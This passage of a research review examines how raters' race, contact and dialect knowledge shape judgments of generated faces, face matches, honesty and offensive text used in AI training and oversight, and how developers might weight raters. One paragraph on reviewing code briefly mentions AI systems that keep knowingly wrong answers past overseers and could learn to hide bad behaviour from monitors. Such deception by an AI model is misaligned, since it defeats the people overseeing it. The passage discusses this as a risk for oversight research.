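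Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, split the answers of the 315 participants by the race of the face.

| Faces | Generated faces judged human | Photographs judged human |
|---|---|---|
| White | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Non-White | 50.5% | 51.3% |

Participants judged generated White faces to be human more often than photographs of White people. Miller and colleagues found the same with 124 White Americans who saw only White faces (65.9% for generated faces against 51.1% for photographs). Sensitivity ($d'$) was −0.49, and a negative value means that people noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

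The original participants, 73% of whom were White, were worst at telling generated faces from photographs when the faces were White. An own-group advantage should have made White viewers good at this. Miller and colleagues also compared White and non-White participants on the White faces and found no significant difference in how often they judged a face human or how well they separated generated faces from photographs. The comparison left out non-White faces, so it covers only half of a crossed design.

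*Subjective Face Recognition Ability Is Linked to Objective Face Memory*, a study of 32 Taiwanese adults, used 96 pictures from the same set. Participants correctly judged 55.0% of South Asian faces, 53.3% of East Asian, 50.4% of Black and 47.3% of White ones. The paper describes this pattern as consistent with an advantage for one's own and similar races. But only the difference between South Asian and White faces was statistically significant, and the earlier, mostly White participants had also done worst with White faces. A simpler explanation is that the generated White faces were harder for everyone to judge.

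In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with the newer StyleGAN3. Participants were more sensitive to non-White generated faces whatever their own ethnicity, though most participants were White. Untrained ordinary participants caught about 30% of the generated faces, and people with exceptional face-recognition skills caught 41%.

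Miller and colleagues attribute the effect to the generator, StyleGAN2. About 69% of the faces in its training data were White, which may have led it to produce White faces close to the average, and viewers mistake some qualities of average faces for signs of a real person. The imbalance also limited the choice of images for another experiment. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* used pictures from this set that 64–84% of people had classified correctly, and only one of the 40 generated faces it selected was White.

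Miller and colleagues also show how much a classifier's accuracy depends on which human judgments it is trained on. They had 610 people rate the White faces on 14 attributes, such as how familiar or well proportioned each face looked. A classifier trained on these ratings, with each face correctly labeled as real or generated, was 94% accurate, so the raters could evidently see useful differences. If the researchers had instead used people's guesses about which faces were real as the labels, the classifier would have learned to label generated White faces as human.

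The race of the face has a less consistent effect with newer generators. In the doctoral thesis *How do the Socio-Cognitive Impacts of Real vs. AI-Generated Facial Expressions*, Lawrence (2025) tested Asian, Black and White faces made with a version of Stable Diffusion. Participants detected generated faces well overall, and especially well when the faces were of people of colour or men. They also tended to call faces generated for every group except White men, so they were more likely to reject a genuine photograph of a Black woman than their ability to tell real faces from generated ones would suggest. In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) paired faces from ChatGPT-4o with poor-quality webcam photographs in two studies of 68 and 101 people. Most participants took the generated faces for real ones, and this was not limited to White faces. By contrast,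 in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, participants classified photographs as real more often than they did racially diverse faces from a diffusion model.

The choice of pictures can change detection rates by far more than any effect of race found so far. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which did not analyse race, tested 1,664 people on portraits made in July 2025 and found an average accuracy of 85.2%. Its participants who used phones recognised 80% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits as generated, whereas participants in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* recognised only 20% of the faces that ChatGPT had generated.

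Image generators can also treat races unequally in ways that viewers notice. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 image generators with three automated measures of attractiveness. Generated faces were usually more attractive than photographs, and the gain was 0.45 to 0.73 standard deviations larger for White faces than for Black ones. Participants in Miller and colleagues' study had correctly treated attractiveness as a sign that a face was generated. If other viewers do the same, the larger gain could make generated White faces easier to detect, the opposite of what happened with StyleGAN2.

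The study closest to a fully crossed design used video. In *Diverse Misinformation*, Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) showed 2,016 Americans two ten-second clips each, telling them the study was about communication styles. The researchers then explained what deepfakes are and asked whether the person in each clip was real. Participants answered correctly only 51% of the time and mistook about 72% of the fake clips for real ones. They also said whether each person looked White or like a person of colour.

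Lovato and colleagues measured accuracy by the correlation between viewers' guesses and the truth, where 0 means chance. White viewers scored 0.05 on clips of White people and −0.05 on other clips. On clips of people of colour, viewers of colour scored 0.09 and White viewers −0.05. If half of those clips were fake, viewers of colour were right about 54% of the time and White viewers about 48%. But White viewers had no significant lead over viewers of colour on clips of White people, so the results meet only half of Matsumoto's stricter test.

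This is some evidence of a small own-group advantage. "People of colour" is a broad category, so many of these viewers must have been judging someone from a different ethnic group. Professional reviewers would know to look for fakes, and in an earlier study with clips from the same collection, people who knew to look for them were right 66% of the time. Knowing the language well may not help much. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), with 110 participants, found no significant difference between native and non-native English speakers in detecting audiovisual deepfakes.

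A moderator who removes a suspected fake makes a gating decision. When raters compare generated images for realism, as they did for the face-swapping paper in the first section, their judgments could be used for training. If generated White faces look more human to everyone, realism labels could favour them even when the rater pool is balanced.

### Confirming a face-recognition match

At automated passport gates and in police searches, a face-recognition system proposes or rejects a match, and a person may check the result. No study appears to have varied the race of both the reviewer and the face while showing reviewers the system's suggestion. Without that suggestion, the task is the same as in the British photo-matching study, where White participants did worse with Asian faces.

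Suggestions change people's answers when they compare faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, labelled each pair of faces with an answer that was usually right but sometimes wrong. In all three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with those of three innocent candidates. They thought a candidate looked more like the criminal if the system had supposedly given that candidate a high score, although the scores were random. In this task, 74% identified an innocent person as the criminal, though some would probably have done so without the scores.

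Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, made the task more realistic. The faces reflected London's ethnic mix, only 10% of the pairs were mismatches, and participants saw the real output of a highly accurate system. Participants who saw only the system's decision were as accurate as those who saw its similarity score, but they leaned more towards answering "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. The system made no mistakes on these faces, and no participant matched its accuracy.

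The White participants' scores from the British study can illustrate how such a leaning could affect an own-race bias. This example assumes that a proposed match shifts their criterion towards "same person" by 0.5 standard deviations, an invented figure, and leaves their sensitivity unchanged.

| Faces | Suggestion | Wrong matches accepted | Right matches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | None | 21% | 26% |
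| White | "Match" | 38% | 13% |
| Asian | None | 37% | 42% |
| Asian | "Match" | 57% | 24% |

If 100 of every 1,000 proposed matches were wrong, the system's suggestions would reduce a reviewer's mistakes on Asian faces from 415 to 274, because most proposals are right. But with them, the reviewer would catch only 43 of the 100 wrong matches, compared with 62 for White faces. Overall accuracy would improve even though the reviewer had become worse at catching the system's errors.

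The shift may also be larger for other-race faces. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that when masks hid part of the face, reviewers became less accurate and relied more on the algorithm, but remained just as confident. People looking at an unfamiliar kind of face also have less usable information. No one has tested whether this makes them defer more to the algorithm, but adding the race of reviewers and faces as variables in one of these experiments would be an easy way to find out.

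The system and the reviewer may also be less accurate on the same faces. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* describes research in which algorithms showed racial differences that grew as comparisons became harder. In one study, researchers could equalise false acceptances between ethnic groups only by setting a different threshold for each. If a system is weakest on Asian faces, a White reviewer is a poor safeguard for those matches.

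In all these experiments, the reviewer's answer settled only the case at hand. It could affect later cases if an operator retrained the system on confirmed matches, since each wrong confirmation would label two people as the same person.

### Judging honesty and emotion in recordings

People detect lies only slightly better than chance, so their accuracy has little room to fall when they judge members of another group. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies by Bond and DePaulo, in which people without special training were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truthful statements and 47% of lies, and judged about 57% of all statements to be true. These rates give a $d'$ of only about 0.2. Even if people only guessed when judging members of another group, their accuracy would be just 4 percentage points below the overall average.

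The tendency to believe what people say can differ much more. In *Adult’s veracity judgments of Black and White children’s statements*, Black and White adults judged children of both races.

| Adults | White children judged to be lying | Black children judged to be lying |
|---|---|---|
| White | 51% | 36% |
| Black | 56% | 35% |

Both groups of adults were more willing to believe Black children than White children, and the difference (15 points for White adults and 21 for Black adults) did not vary significantly with the adults' race. White adults therefore leaned against children of their own race, although a study of Black adults alone would have appeared to show in-group favouritism. The study also looked at concern about seeming prejudiced, which might explain White adults' answers but less obviously those of Black adults.

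These percentages measure belief, not accuracy, so they don't support an own-group advantage in detecting lies. They also concern real children, and no study that crosses rater group with speaker group appears to have tested how people judge the sincerity of AI-generated speech. Such judgments would feed into training if raters chose the more sincere of two synthetic voices. A reviewer who checks calls that an AI system has flagged as fraudulent would only be approving or rejecting a decision, not supplying training data.

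An own-group advantage is more plausible for emotion, since the Canadian and Chinese listeners in Montreal recognised emotion more accurately in their own language. Those recordings were of human speakers, though, and a synthetic voice may express emotion differently.

In a second study, Lawrence asked participants to rate the emotions in generated faces and photographs. The intended emotion was generally weaker and harder to identify in the generated faces, but anger in Black women was more intense and easier to identify in them than in the photographs. A reviewer who checked only whether the expression matched the prompt would approve those pictures without noticing the stereotype of Black women as angry.

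### Reviewing text and code

Many oversight judgments involve no face or voice. The laboratory effects depend on facial structure, muscle movements or vocal tone, and an engineer has none of these cues when reviewing an AI agent's code or reading its written reasoning before approving an action. The engineer needs to know programming to notice that a script will delete the wrong files. Sharing an ethnic group with anyone would also not help an overseer catch some of the most serious failures. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers survive scrutiny by human overseers even though it knows they are wrong.

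Familiarity with a way of writing could still matter. Someone checking whether a chatbot properly answered a question written in African American Language must understand the question. The Philadelphia court reporters' results suggest that assigning reviewers by race would be a poor substitute for finding people who know the dialect. Reviewers may also find an argument harder to follow in a second language, or miss a fault in code written in an unfamiliar style. These gaps in knowledge may be more common in some groups than others, but they don't come from how reviewers perceive people.

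People's tendency to follow a system's suggestion may carry over from faces to text more readily than own-race bias does. If AI takes over part of the oversight, as Google DeepMind plans, human reviewers will be in a similar position to people checking face matches. The face experiments can't show how much code reviewers would defer to the AI's help.

A reviewer's misreading can affect more than one decision if developers use the review to train a system. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid training a system on its monitor's verdicts, because the system could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. If developers follow that advice, a reviewer who misunderstands a message while monitoring may still block a harmless action or allow a harmful one, but the mistake does not become a training label.

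## Contact, expertise and training of raters

A developer whose raters misjudge some faces or ways of speaking could look for better raters before trying to correct the labels. For judging faces, the best-supported choice is to hire people from the group in the pictures. Contact with that group in adulthood makes little difference, and even people with an exceptional memory for faces have an own-race bias. Training looks more promising than contact, but the evidence for it is limited.

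### Contact with other groups

Most theories of the own-race bias predict that it shrinks as people spend more time with members of another race. *Does Cross-Race Contact Improve Cross-Race Face Perception?* (Singh, Mellinger and colleagues, 2021) pooled 207 statistical tests of this prediction from 65 papers. More contact went with a smaller bias, but the correlation was only −0.148, so contact accounted for about 2% of the variation in the bias. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and correcting for an estimated 26 missing tests reduced the correlation to −0.050, at which contact accounts for about 0.25% of the variation.

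If a developer hired only the tenth of White raters who had the most contact with another race, their contact would average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of −0.148 between contact and own-race bias, their bias would be about 0.26 standard deviations smaller than average. In *Real-life outgroup exposure, self-reported outgroup contact and the other-race effect*, Stelter, Simon and colleagues (2023) measured an average bias of 1.26 standard deviations in a group of White Americans. Hiring this way would therefore remove about a fifth of the bias, or only 7% if the corrected correlation is right.

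People may misremember how much contact they have had, which could hide a stronger relationship between contact and bias. Stelter and colleagues also used more objective measures in six studies with 2,660 participants in the United States and Germany. They looked up the racial make-up of participants' areas, and in one study they tracked participants' movements by GPS for two weeks. None of these measures predicted the size of the bias. People can live near members of another race without getting to know them, but a rater's location is often the only information about contact that a recruitment platform can give a developer.

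The age at which people have contact with another group may matter more than the amount. *A critical period for faces* (McKone, Wan and colleagues, 2019) tested 373 White and Asian students in Australia on faces from their own group and another. The students also reported how many of their classmates, friends and neighbours at different ages came from each group. All 20 correlations with contact between the ages of 5 and 12 went in the predicted direction, and 13 were significant. With enough contact at that age, the own-group bias disappeared. Of the 29 correlations with adult contact, 10 went against the prediction and only one was significant in the predicted direction. Among Asian students who had moved to Australia as adults and been there for between one month and five years, those who had been there longer showed no less bias.

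Adult contact was associated with a greater willingness to marry someone of another race. Raters with many adult friends from another group may therefore be less prone to favouritism without seeing that group's faces more accurately.

Other results suggest that adult contact helps a little. Singh and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.128 for contact after the age of 18, compared with −0.25 to −0.34 for contact at younger ages. The difference between contact before and after the age of 12 was not statistically significant. In *The effect of implicit racial bias on recognition of other-race faces*, White students in Abu Dhabi who had more experience with Asian people recognised Asian faces better. Still, a developer who wants to recruit raters who have had contact with other groups would probably learn more by asking where they went to primary school than about their current friends.

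Growing up in a diverse country doesn't always prevent own-race bias in recognizing faces. Wong, Stephen and Keeble (2020), in *The Own-Race Bias for Face Recognition in a Multiracial Society*, tested Chinese, Malay and Indian students in Malaysia, along with British exchange students. When the researchers cropped the faces to hide the hair and ears, every group showed some own-race bias, though it was weaker among Indian students. Many of the Malaysians had less contact with other groups than the country's diversity suggests. On a scale from 1 to 5, Chinese students rated their contact with Chinese people at 4.60 and with Malays at 2.49, although Malays make up half the population. Contact did not reliably predict an individual's bias, but with only 22 to 26 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

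When Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants and left the hair and outline of the face visible, the own-race bias was no longer significant. Raters who compare portraits can usually see the hair too, but it could mislead them. If an image generator copies a person's hairstyle well but gets the jaw and eyes wrong, as in the imagined portrait at the start, a rater who relies on the hair would miss the mistake.

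### Exceptional recognisers and forensic examiners

Some police forces use "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Bate, Bennetts and colleagues tested eight of them, all White British police officers, in *The Limits of Super Recognition*. On memory tests, they scored 91.8% with White faces and 85.8% with Chinese faces. This gap of 6 percentage points did not differ significantly from the 4-point gap among ordinary White participants.

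All eight super-recognisers scored well above the average White participant on Chinese faces, but the difference was statistically significant for only three. Seven of the eight scored less than one standard deviation above the average for ordinary Asian participants. A White super-recogniser may therefore be only somewhat better at judging Asian portraits than a typical Asian rater, who is much easier to find. Robertson, Black and colleagues (2019) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Super-Recognisers show an advantage for other race face identification*, but they compared super-recognisers with other White participants. Super-recognisers can do better than other White people on another race's faces and still have an own-race bias.

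Professional experience with a group may not help much either. *Enhanced Matching of Children's Faces in "Super-Recognisers" But Not High-Contact Controls* (Bate, Bennetts and colleagues, 2020) found that adults who had a lot of contact with young children matched children's faces no better than other adults. Some super-recognisers did better than both groups, but super-recognisers overall had a larger own-age bias.

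Forensic facial examiners compare photographs professionally. In Yates, Cavazos and Jeckeln (2024), *Perceptual Expertise of Forensic Examiners and Reviewers*, examiners outperformed untrained people on faces of their own race but did only about as well as them on other-race faces. The examiners worked under laboratory conditions and couldn't follow their usual procedures, so they might do better in real casework. Their written guidelines, according to *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, call for a detailed description and comparison of features across the whole face, which could in principle make up for a lack of familiarity.

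*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* compared examiners, other passport staff and students on faces that software had selected as possible matches. The differences between these groups were about the same for White and non-White faces, so the examiners' skill carried over to non-White faces. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and participants as a whole did slightly better with non-White faces (52.3% against 48.1%). The software may have selected less similar faces for non-White people, which would have made those faces easier for everyone.

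### Training people to see differences

Training in telling individuals apart seems to reduce the own-race bias more than everyday contact does. Across nine tests of such training, Singh and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.382 between training and the bias. With equal numbers of trained and untrained participants, that is a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. In one of these studies, by Lebrecht and colleagues (2009), White participants spent five sessions learning to distinguish individual Black or Asian faces. Their bias then shrank for faces of the practised race that they had not seen in training.

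With only nine tests, the correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.17 and −0.56. Two of the studies trained infants, who may learn new kinds of face much more easily than adult raters. McKone and colleagues cite research in which adults improved somewhat after several thousand trials with feedback on each answer. At five seconds a trial, 3,000 trials would take about four hours. A company could afford that for long-term staff, but not for crowdworkers who each label a few dozen pairs. It would also need to retest its staff months later, because the improvement may not last.

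Comparing faces feature by feature takes less preparation. In *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, Towler and colleagues had participants rate the similarity of 11 features, such as the ears, jawline and nose, before deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. This made participants more accurate when the photographs showed the same person, but not when they showed different people. The gain wasn't just a greater readiness to answer "same", because that would have made participants worse at spotting different people. But the method wouldn't help a reviewer trying to catch wrong matches. The experiment did not test whether the method reduces the own-race bias, and according to the paper, there is little evidence on whether professional courses in feature comparison work.

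The easiest approach is to ask raters to pay attention to what makes each person an individual. Hugenberg and colleagues (2007), whose work Singh and colleagues describe, told participants to do this with other-race faces, and the bias shrank or disappeared. Similar instructions had no effect when McKone and colleagues gave them to Asian and White participants in Australia. They suggest that the instructions help only where a difference in social status makes people pay less attention to another group, as with White Americans looking at Black faces. That would explain both results, but the countries also differed in other ways.

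Some instructions might make raters worse. In *Memory for diverse faces in a racially attentive context*, identifying the race of each face while studying it was associated with a larger bias against remembering Black faces among White participants. A developer who asks raters to record the race of the person in a picture, perhaps to check the dataset for balance, should therefore ask after they have judged the likeness. Bonuses may have mixed effects. *Impact of interracial contact on inferring mental states from facial expressions* found that motivating White participants made them better at reading mental states from faces if they had a lot of interracial contact, but worse if they had little. The effect was similar for White and Black faces, so motivation changed their general skill rather than their own-group advantage.

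Developers can also change what raters see. In *Own and other race face learning in high and low variability*, Kho and colleagues (2025) showed Chinese Malaysian and White participants either varied or similar photographs of each person. The varied photographs helped participants recognise both own-race and other-race faces in a later memory test, but helped them match only own-race faces to names. Giving raters several different reference photographs might therefore help them judge a likeness, but probably wouldn't close the gap between groups.

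Short training has worked well for detecting generated faces. Gray and colleagues spent about five minutes teaching participants to look for rendering mistakes, such as strange hair or the wrong number of teeth. Ordinary participants then caught 51% of the generated faces, compared with about 30% without training, and super-recognisers caught 64%, compared with about 41%. Trained participants were also better at telling generated faces from real ones, so they were not just calling more faces generated. But newer generators may not make the same mistakes, and this training has little to do with own-group perception, because such mistakes look wrong on a face of any race.

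### Knowing the community or the dialect

Training someone to read faces more accurately should raise their sensitivity, while teaching them what a developer considers offensive may only shift their criterion. In text annotation, it is often hard to tell which has happened.

Patton and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared how graduate students and Chicago-based experts who knew the local context labelled tweets from a project on aggression and loss among gang-involved young people. The two groups disagreed often enough for the researchers to argue that such work needs people who know the community. An outsider could easily mistake a song lyric for a threat, or miss a real threat in a local place name. But disagreement alone doesn't show which group was right, and the best check would be to ask the people who wrote the tweets what they meant.

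Later work suggests that belonging to a community doesn't guarantee such knowledge. The Black court reporters in Philadelphia often didn't speak African American Language (AAL), and neither their race nor their professional training made up for that.

Telling raters about a dialect is much easier than teaching it to them. In a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, crowdworkers labelled tweets in AAL. One group received no extra information, a second was told which dialect the tweet appeared to be in, and a third was also prompted to think about the author's likely race. Both treatments made workers less likely to call the tweets offensive.

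Sap and colleagues presented this as a way to reduce racial bias in labels, and it may well do so. However, the information didn't explain what any sentence meant. Some workers may have realised they had misread a tweet, while others may have understood it all along and become more lenient. The invented figures below show how similar the two effects can look if nine tweets in ten are harmless.

| Raters | Harmless tweets flagged | Insulting tweets flagged | d′ | All tweets flagged |
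|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without dialect information | 40% | 80% | 1.1 | 44% |
| More lenient with it | 23% | 63% | 1.1 | 27% |
| Better at understanding with it | 23% | 80% | 1.6 | 29% |

The number of flagged tweets alone would barely distinguish the two cases, because it drops by almost the same amount in both. But the lenient raters now miss over a third of the insults, while the raters who understand more still miss only a fifth. To separate these effects, a study would need insulting and harmless tweets whose meaning AAL speakers had confirmed. It should also include tweets in other varieties of English, to check whether the information simply makes raters more cautious about flagging anything.

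The difference would also matter for a reward model. Better understanding should improve raters' choices between two replies in AAL, while mere reluctance to flag AAL may not affect them. But when only one reply is in AAL, raters who know the purpose of the information might favour that reply to avoid seeming prejudiced, which would replace a bias against AAL with a bias towards it.

The effect of training raters on written guidelines is ambiguous in the same way. If trained raters agree with the guidelines more often, they may have learned to notice harms they used to miss, or they may have learned only what the developer counts as harmful. A developer could check by showing them new pairs of examples with a known difference, such as two versions of a story, only one of which contains a coded insult. Raters who have learned to notice more should be able to identify the difference, even if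 they don't think it matters.

### What a developer could expect

The British photo-matching study gives a rough idea of how much recruitment could improve judgments of likeness. White participants matched Asian faces correctly about 60.5% of the time, 16 percentage points less often than White faces. Selecting the 10% of White raters with the most contact with Asian people would close about 7% to 21% of that gap, if the memory studies are a fair guide to matching. The last column shows the reward margin between a good and a poor likeness if raters chose the better portrait as often as participants matched faces correctly.

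| Raters judging Asian faces | Correct answers | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| White raters | 60.5% | 0.43 |
| White raters with the most contact | 61.6–63.8% | 0.47–0.57 |
| Asian raters | 71.5% | 0.92 |

Hiring Asian raters would roughly double the margin, while hiring raters for contact would increase it by a third at most. But the studies of Korean adoptees and South Africans suggest that the gain from hiring Asian raters depends on where they grew up.

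A more direct approach is to test raters on the kind of faces they will judge. *Constructing the Cross-race Triad Identity Matching (CRTIM) test* (Jeckeln and O'Toole, 2025) describes a test in development that uses African American and White faces, created because no public test compared how well people identify own-race and other-race faces. Developers should select raters by their accuracy on each group's faces, not by the size of their bias. The bias is the difference between two scores, so it contains the measurement error of both, and people's biases on two occasions correlated only 0.21 in Brigham's study. Bate and colleagues report reliabilities of about 0.9 for versions of a standard memory test with White and Chinese faces. These figures measure different kinds of reliability, but they suggest that people who are good at recognizing Chinese faces are much easier to find than people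 without a bias.

The same approach would work for AAL. A developer could ask applicants to paraphrase sentences such as "Don't nobody never say nothing to them" and hire those who do so accurately, whatever their race. No such test can identify the best raters for judging whether a stereotype is harmful. Hiring more people from the affected group may add knowledge that other raters lack, but it also changes whose standards the labels reflect.

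## Pooling, weighting and calibrating raters

A developer who cannot find better raters can still combine the existing raters' labels more carefully. Weighting helps if some raters are more accurate than others and the developer knows which ones. The developer can find an error that all the raters share only by comparing their labels with a reference that doesn't depend on those raters, such as the known amount by which a portrait was altered.

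### Averaging a crowd

In the British photo-matching study, White participants were correct on Asian faces about 60.5% of the time, and Asian participants about 71.5%. If White raters made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of five would be correct 69% of the time. It would take seven White raters (72%) to do slightly better than one Asian rater.

Votes discard information about how sure each rater was. If raters instead score how alike two faces look, the developer can average the scores. Averaging $n$ scores raises sensitivity to

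$$d'_n = d'\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between raters' errors. White participants had a $d'$ of 0.53 with Asian faces, and Asian participants had one of about 1.14. With independent errors, the average of five White raters would reach 1.19. But as the crowd grows, the formula approaches $d'/\sqrt{\rho}$, so if the correlation is above about 0.22, no number of White raters will match one Asian rater. Some correlation is likely, since participants in the British study tended to find the same pairs difficult.

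### Keeping every rating

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling raters' disagreement over toxicity by training the same seven language models on each version of the data. Each response had about three raters.

| Method | Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
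| One rater's answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

The unanimous version did worst, but it was by far the smallest, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses. Size can't explain why averaging did so much better than majority voting, since both produced one label per response. Majority voting probably did worse because three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, so their majority vote often amounted to picking one rater's answer.

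They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. Averaging also replaces the disagreement with a single number, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so using all the answers seems to be what matters. Reducing the scale to three or two points also weakened the effect, to −0.225 and −0.198 respectively.

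Keeping all ratings requires little beyond longer training. However, the experiment measured how far toxicity fell, not whether the labels were right. If most raters misread African American Language (AAL), keeping all their ratings will preserve the misreading.

### Weighting raters to match a population

If a pool has too few raters from one group, the developer can give their labels more weight. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on representing disagreement, write the answer of a whole population as a weighted sum of its groups' answers:

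$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g(x)\, P(y \mid x, g)$$

Here $P(y \mid x, g)$ is the share of group $g$ that gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $w_g$ is the group's share of the population. The groups must not overlap, so a developer can't add up separate results for women and for Black people.

Suppose a pool has 80 raters from group A and 20 from group B, but the target population is evenly split. Each label from A gets a weight of 0.625 and each label from B a weight of 2.5. In the earlier worked example, this would raise the share of correct labels on B's portraits from 78% to 82.5% and lower it on A's from 87% to 82.5%. Weighting also reduces precision, because the 100 weighted raters provide only as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. The loss is larger when a developer weights by several characteristics at once and some combinations contain only a few people.

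Population weights make sense when the question is what the public finds offensive. They are poorly suited to judging likeness, where raters from group B should count for more on portraits of group B and less on portraits of group A, whatever their share of the population.

Matching the whole population can also hide large errors about groups within it. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose an option. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts the overall 50%, but it is wrong by 60 points about each group.

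### Weighting raters by their accuracy

For questions with a right answer, a developer could estimate each rater's accuracy separately for each target group. One way is to add two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P_u(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\big(\beta_{u,t}\,(r_1 - r_2) + b_u\,(a_1 - a_2)\big)$$

The parameter $\beta_{u,t}$ is the reliability parameter from the first section, with a separate value for each rater $u$ and target group $t$. The second term models the rater's leanings. If $a$ is 1 for a reply in AAL and 0 for any other, $b_u$ measures how strongly the rater favours or avoids AAL at equal quality. The developer keeps the scores $r$ and drops $b$.

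Once the developer knows each rater's accuracy $p$ on a target group, the best way to combine independent votes is to weight each one by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The table shows the result when four raters from A and one from B judge a portrait of someone from B. The middle row uses the British figures for White and Asian participants.

| Accuracy of A's raters | Accuracy of B's rater | Simple majority correct | Weighted vote correct |
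|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 60.5% | 71.5% | 72.9% | 73.6% |
| 55% | 90% | 72.2% | 90.0% |

Weighting raters helps a lot when most of them are close to guessing, because it lets the one accurate rater decide, but it adds little otherwise. With the British figures, a simple majority of five Asian raters would be right 86% of the time, so recruiting such raters would help far more than weighting the existing pool.

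Estimating the parameters is harder. Labels depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in quality, so raters who see poorly produce the same pattern of labels as portraits that are nearly equal. If every rater has the same bias against AAL, the labels look the same as they would if the AAL replies were worse. Comparing raters with each other doesn't solve this, and it may make the only rater who understands the dialect look the least reliable.

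*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2026) takes a related approach with DEM-MoE, a model that uses raters' demographics to predict their answers. It does especially well on datasets with a lot of disagreement, but it doesn't predict how often members of a group would be right.

### Test items with known answers

A developer can separate these possibilities by mixing test items into the raters' ordinary work. To test judgments of likeness, the items could be pairs that include an altered portrait, with equal numbers for each target group. To test comprehension of AAL, they could be AAL sentences to paraphrase. Pairs of equally good replies that differ only in dialect would reveal a bias that all the raters share.

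Measuring individual raters this way takes many test pairs. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time on one group's portraits and 75% on another's. With 50 test pairs for each group, the standard error of the 15-point gap is about 7 points, so the gap would be barely detectable. Crowdworkers may not label that many pairs in total. For them, the developer could start from the average for similar raters and adjust it only as far as each rater's own answers justify.

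Test items work less well for judgments of harm. If the people who wrote the answer key saw only a compliment in the story about the articulate lawyer, a rater who recognised the stereotype would score lower.

### Weighting individual labels

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change the weight of each label instead of each rater. An AI judge estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias, such as giving too much importance to the first piece of information, influenced the choice. The reward margin in the Bradley–Terry formula is then multiplied by

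$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

The weight is one half when $D$ equals the threshold $\theta$, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls as $D$ rises above $\theta$. For example, if $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a label with a 20% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

Horter and colleagues tested this on simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The original model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a model trained with equal weights and 67.6% for one trained with adjusted weights. The method can overturn a three-to-one majority because the correct answer scores higher whenever each label favouring it has more than three times the weight of each biased label.

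The gains depended on whether the judge could detect the bias. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%.

None of these labels came from real raters, and the researchers left out stereotyping because they considered it a social bias, so it is unclear how well the method would work for in-group errors. When raters judge likeness, a judge that could tell when a rater had picked the wrong portrait could pick the right one itself. The method is more promising for misread dialect if the judge knows the dialect better than the raters do, but base models are also worse at predicting AAL.

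Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which human preferences to trust risks paternalism. The risk seems greater for judgments of harm than for their test questions, which had correct answers. If the model classified the flag on the articulate lawyer as oversensitivity, it would give the flag almost no weight, and the developer might never notice.

### Removing inconsistent raters

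Some raters contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that many preference labels don't record genuine preferences, found a PRISM participant who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

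When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Besides reducing noise, filtering made the standard stricter, because the less consistent half of the annotators had rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. That may be an improvement, but the study has no independent measure of harm to show it, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

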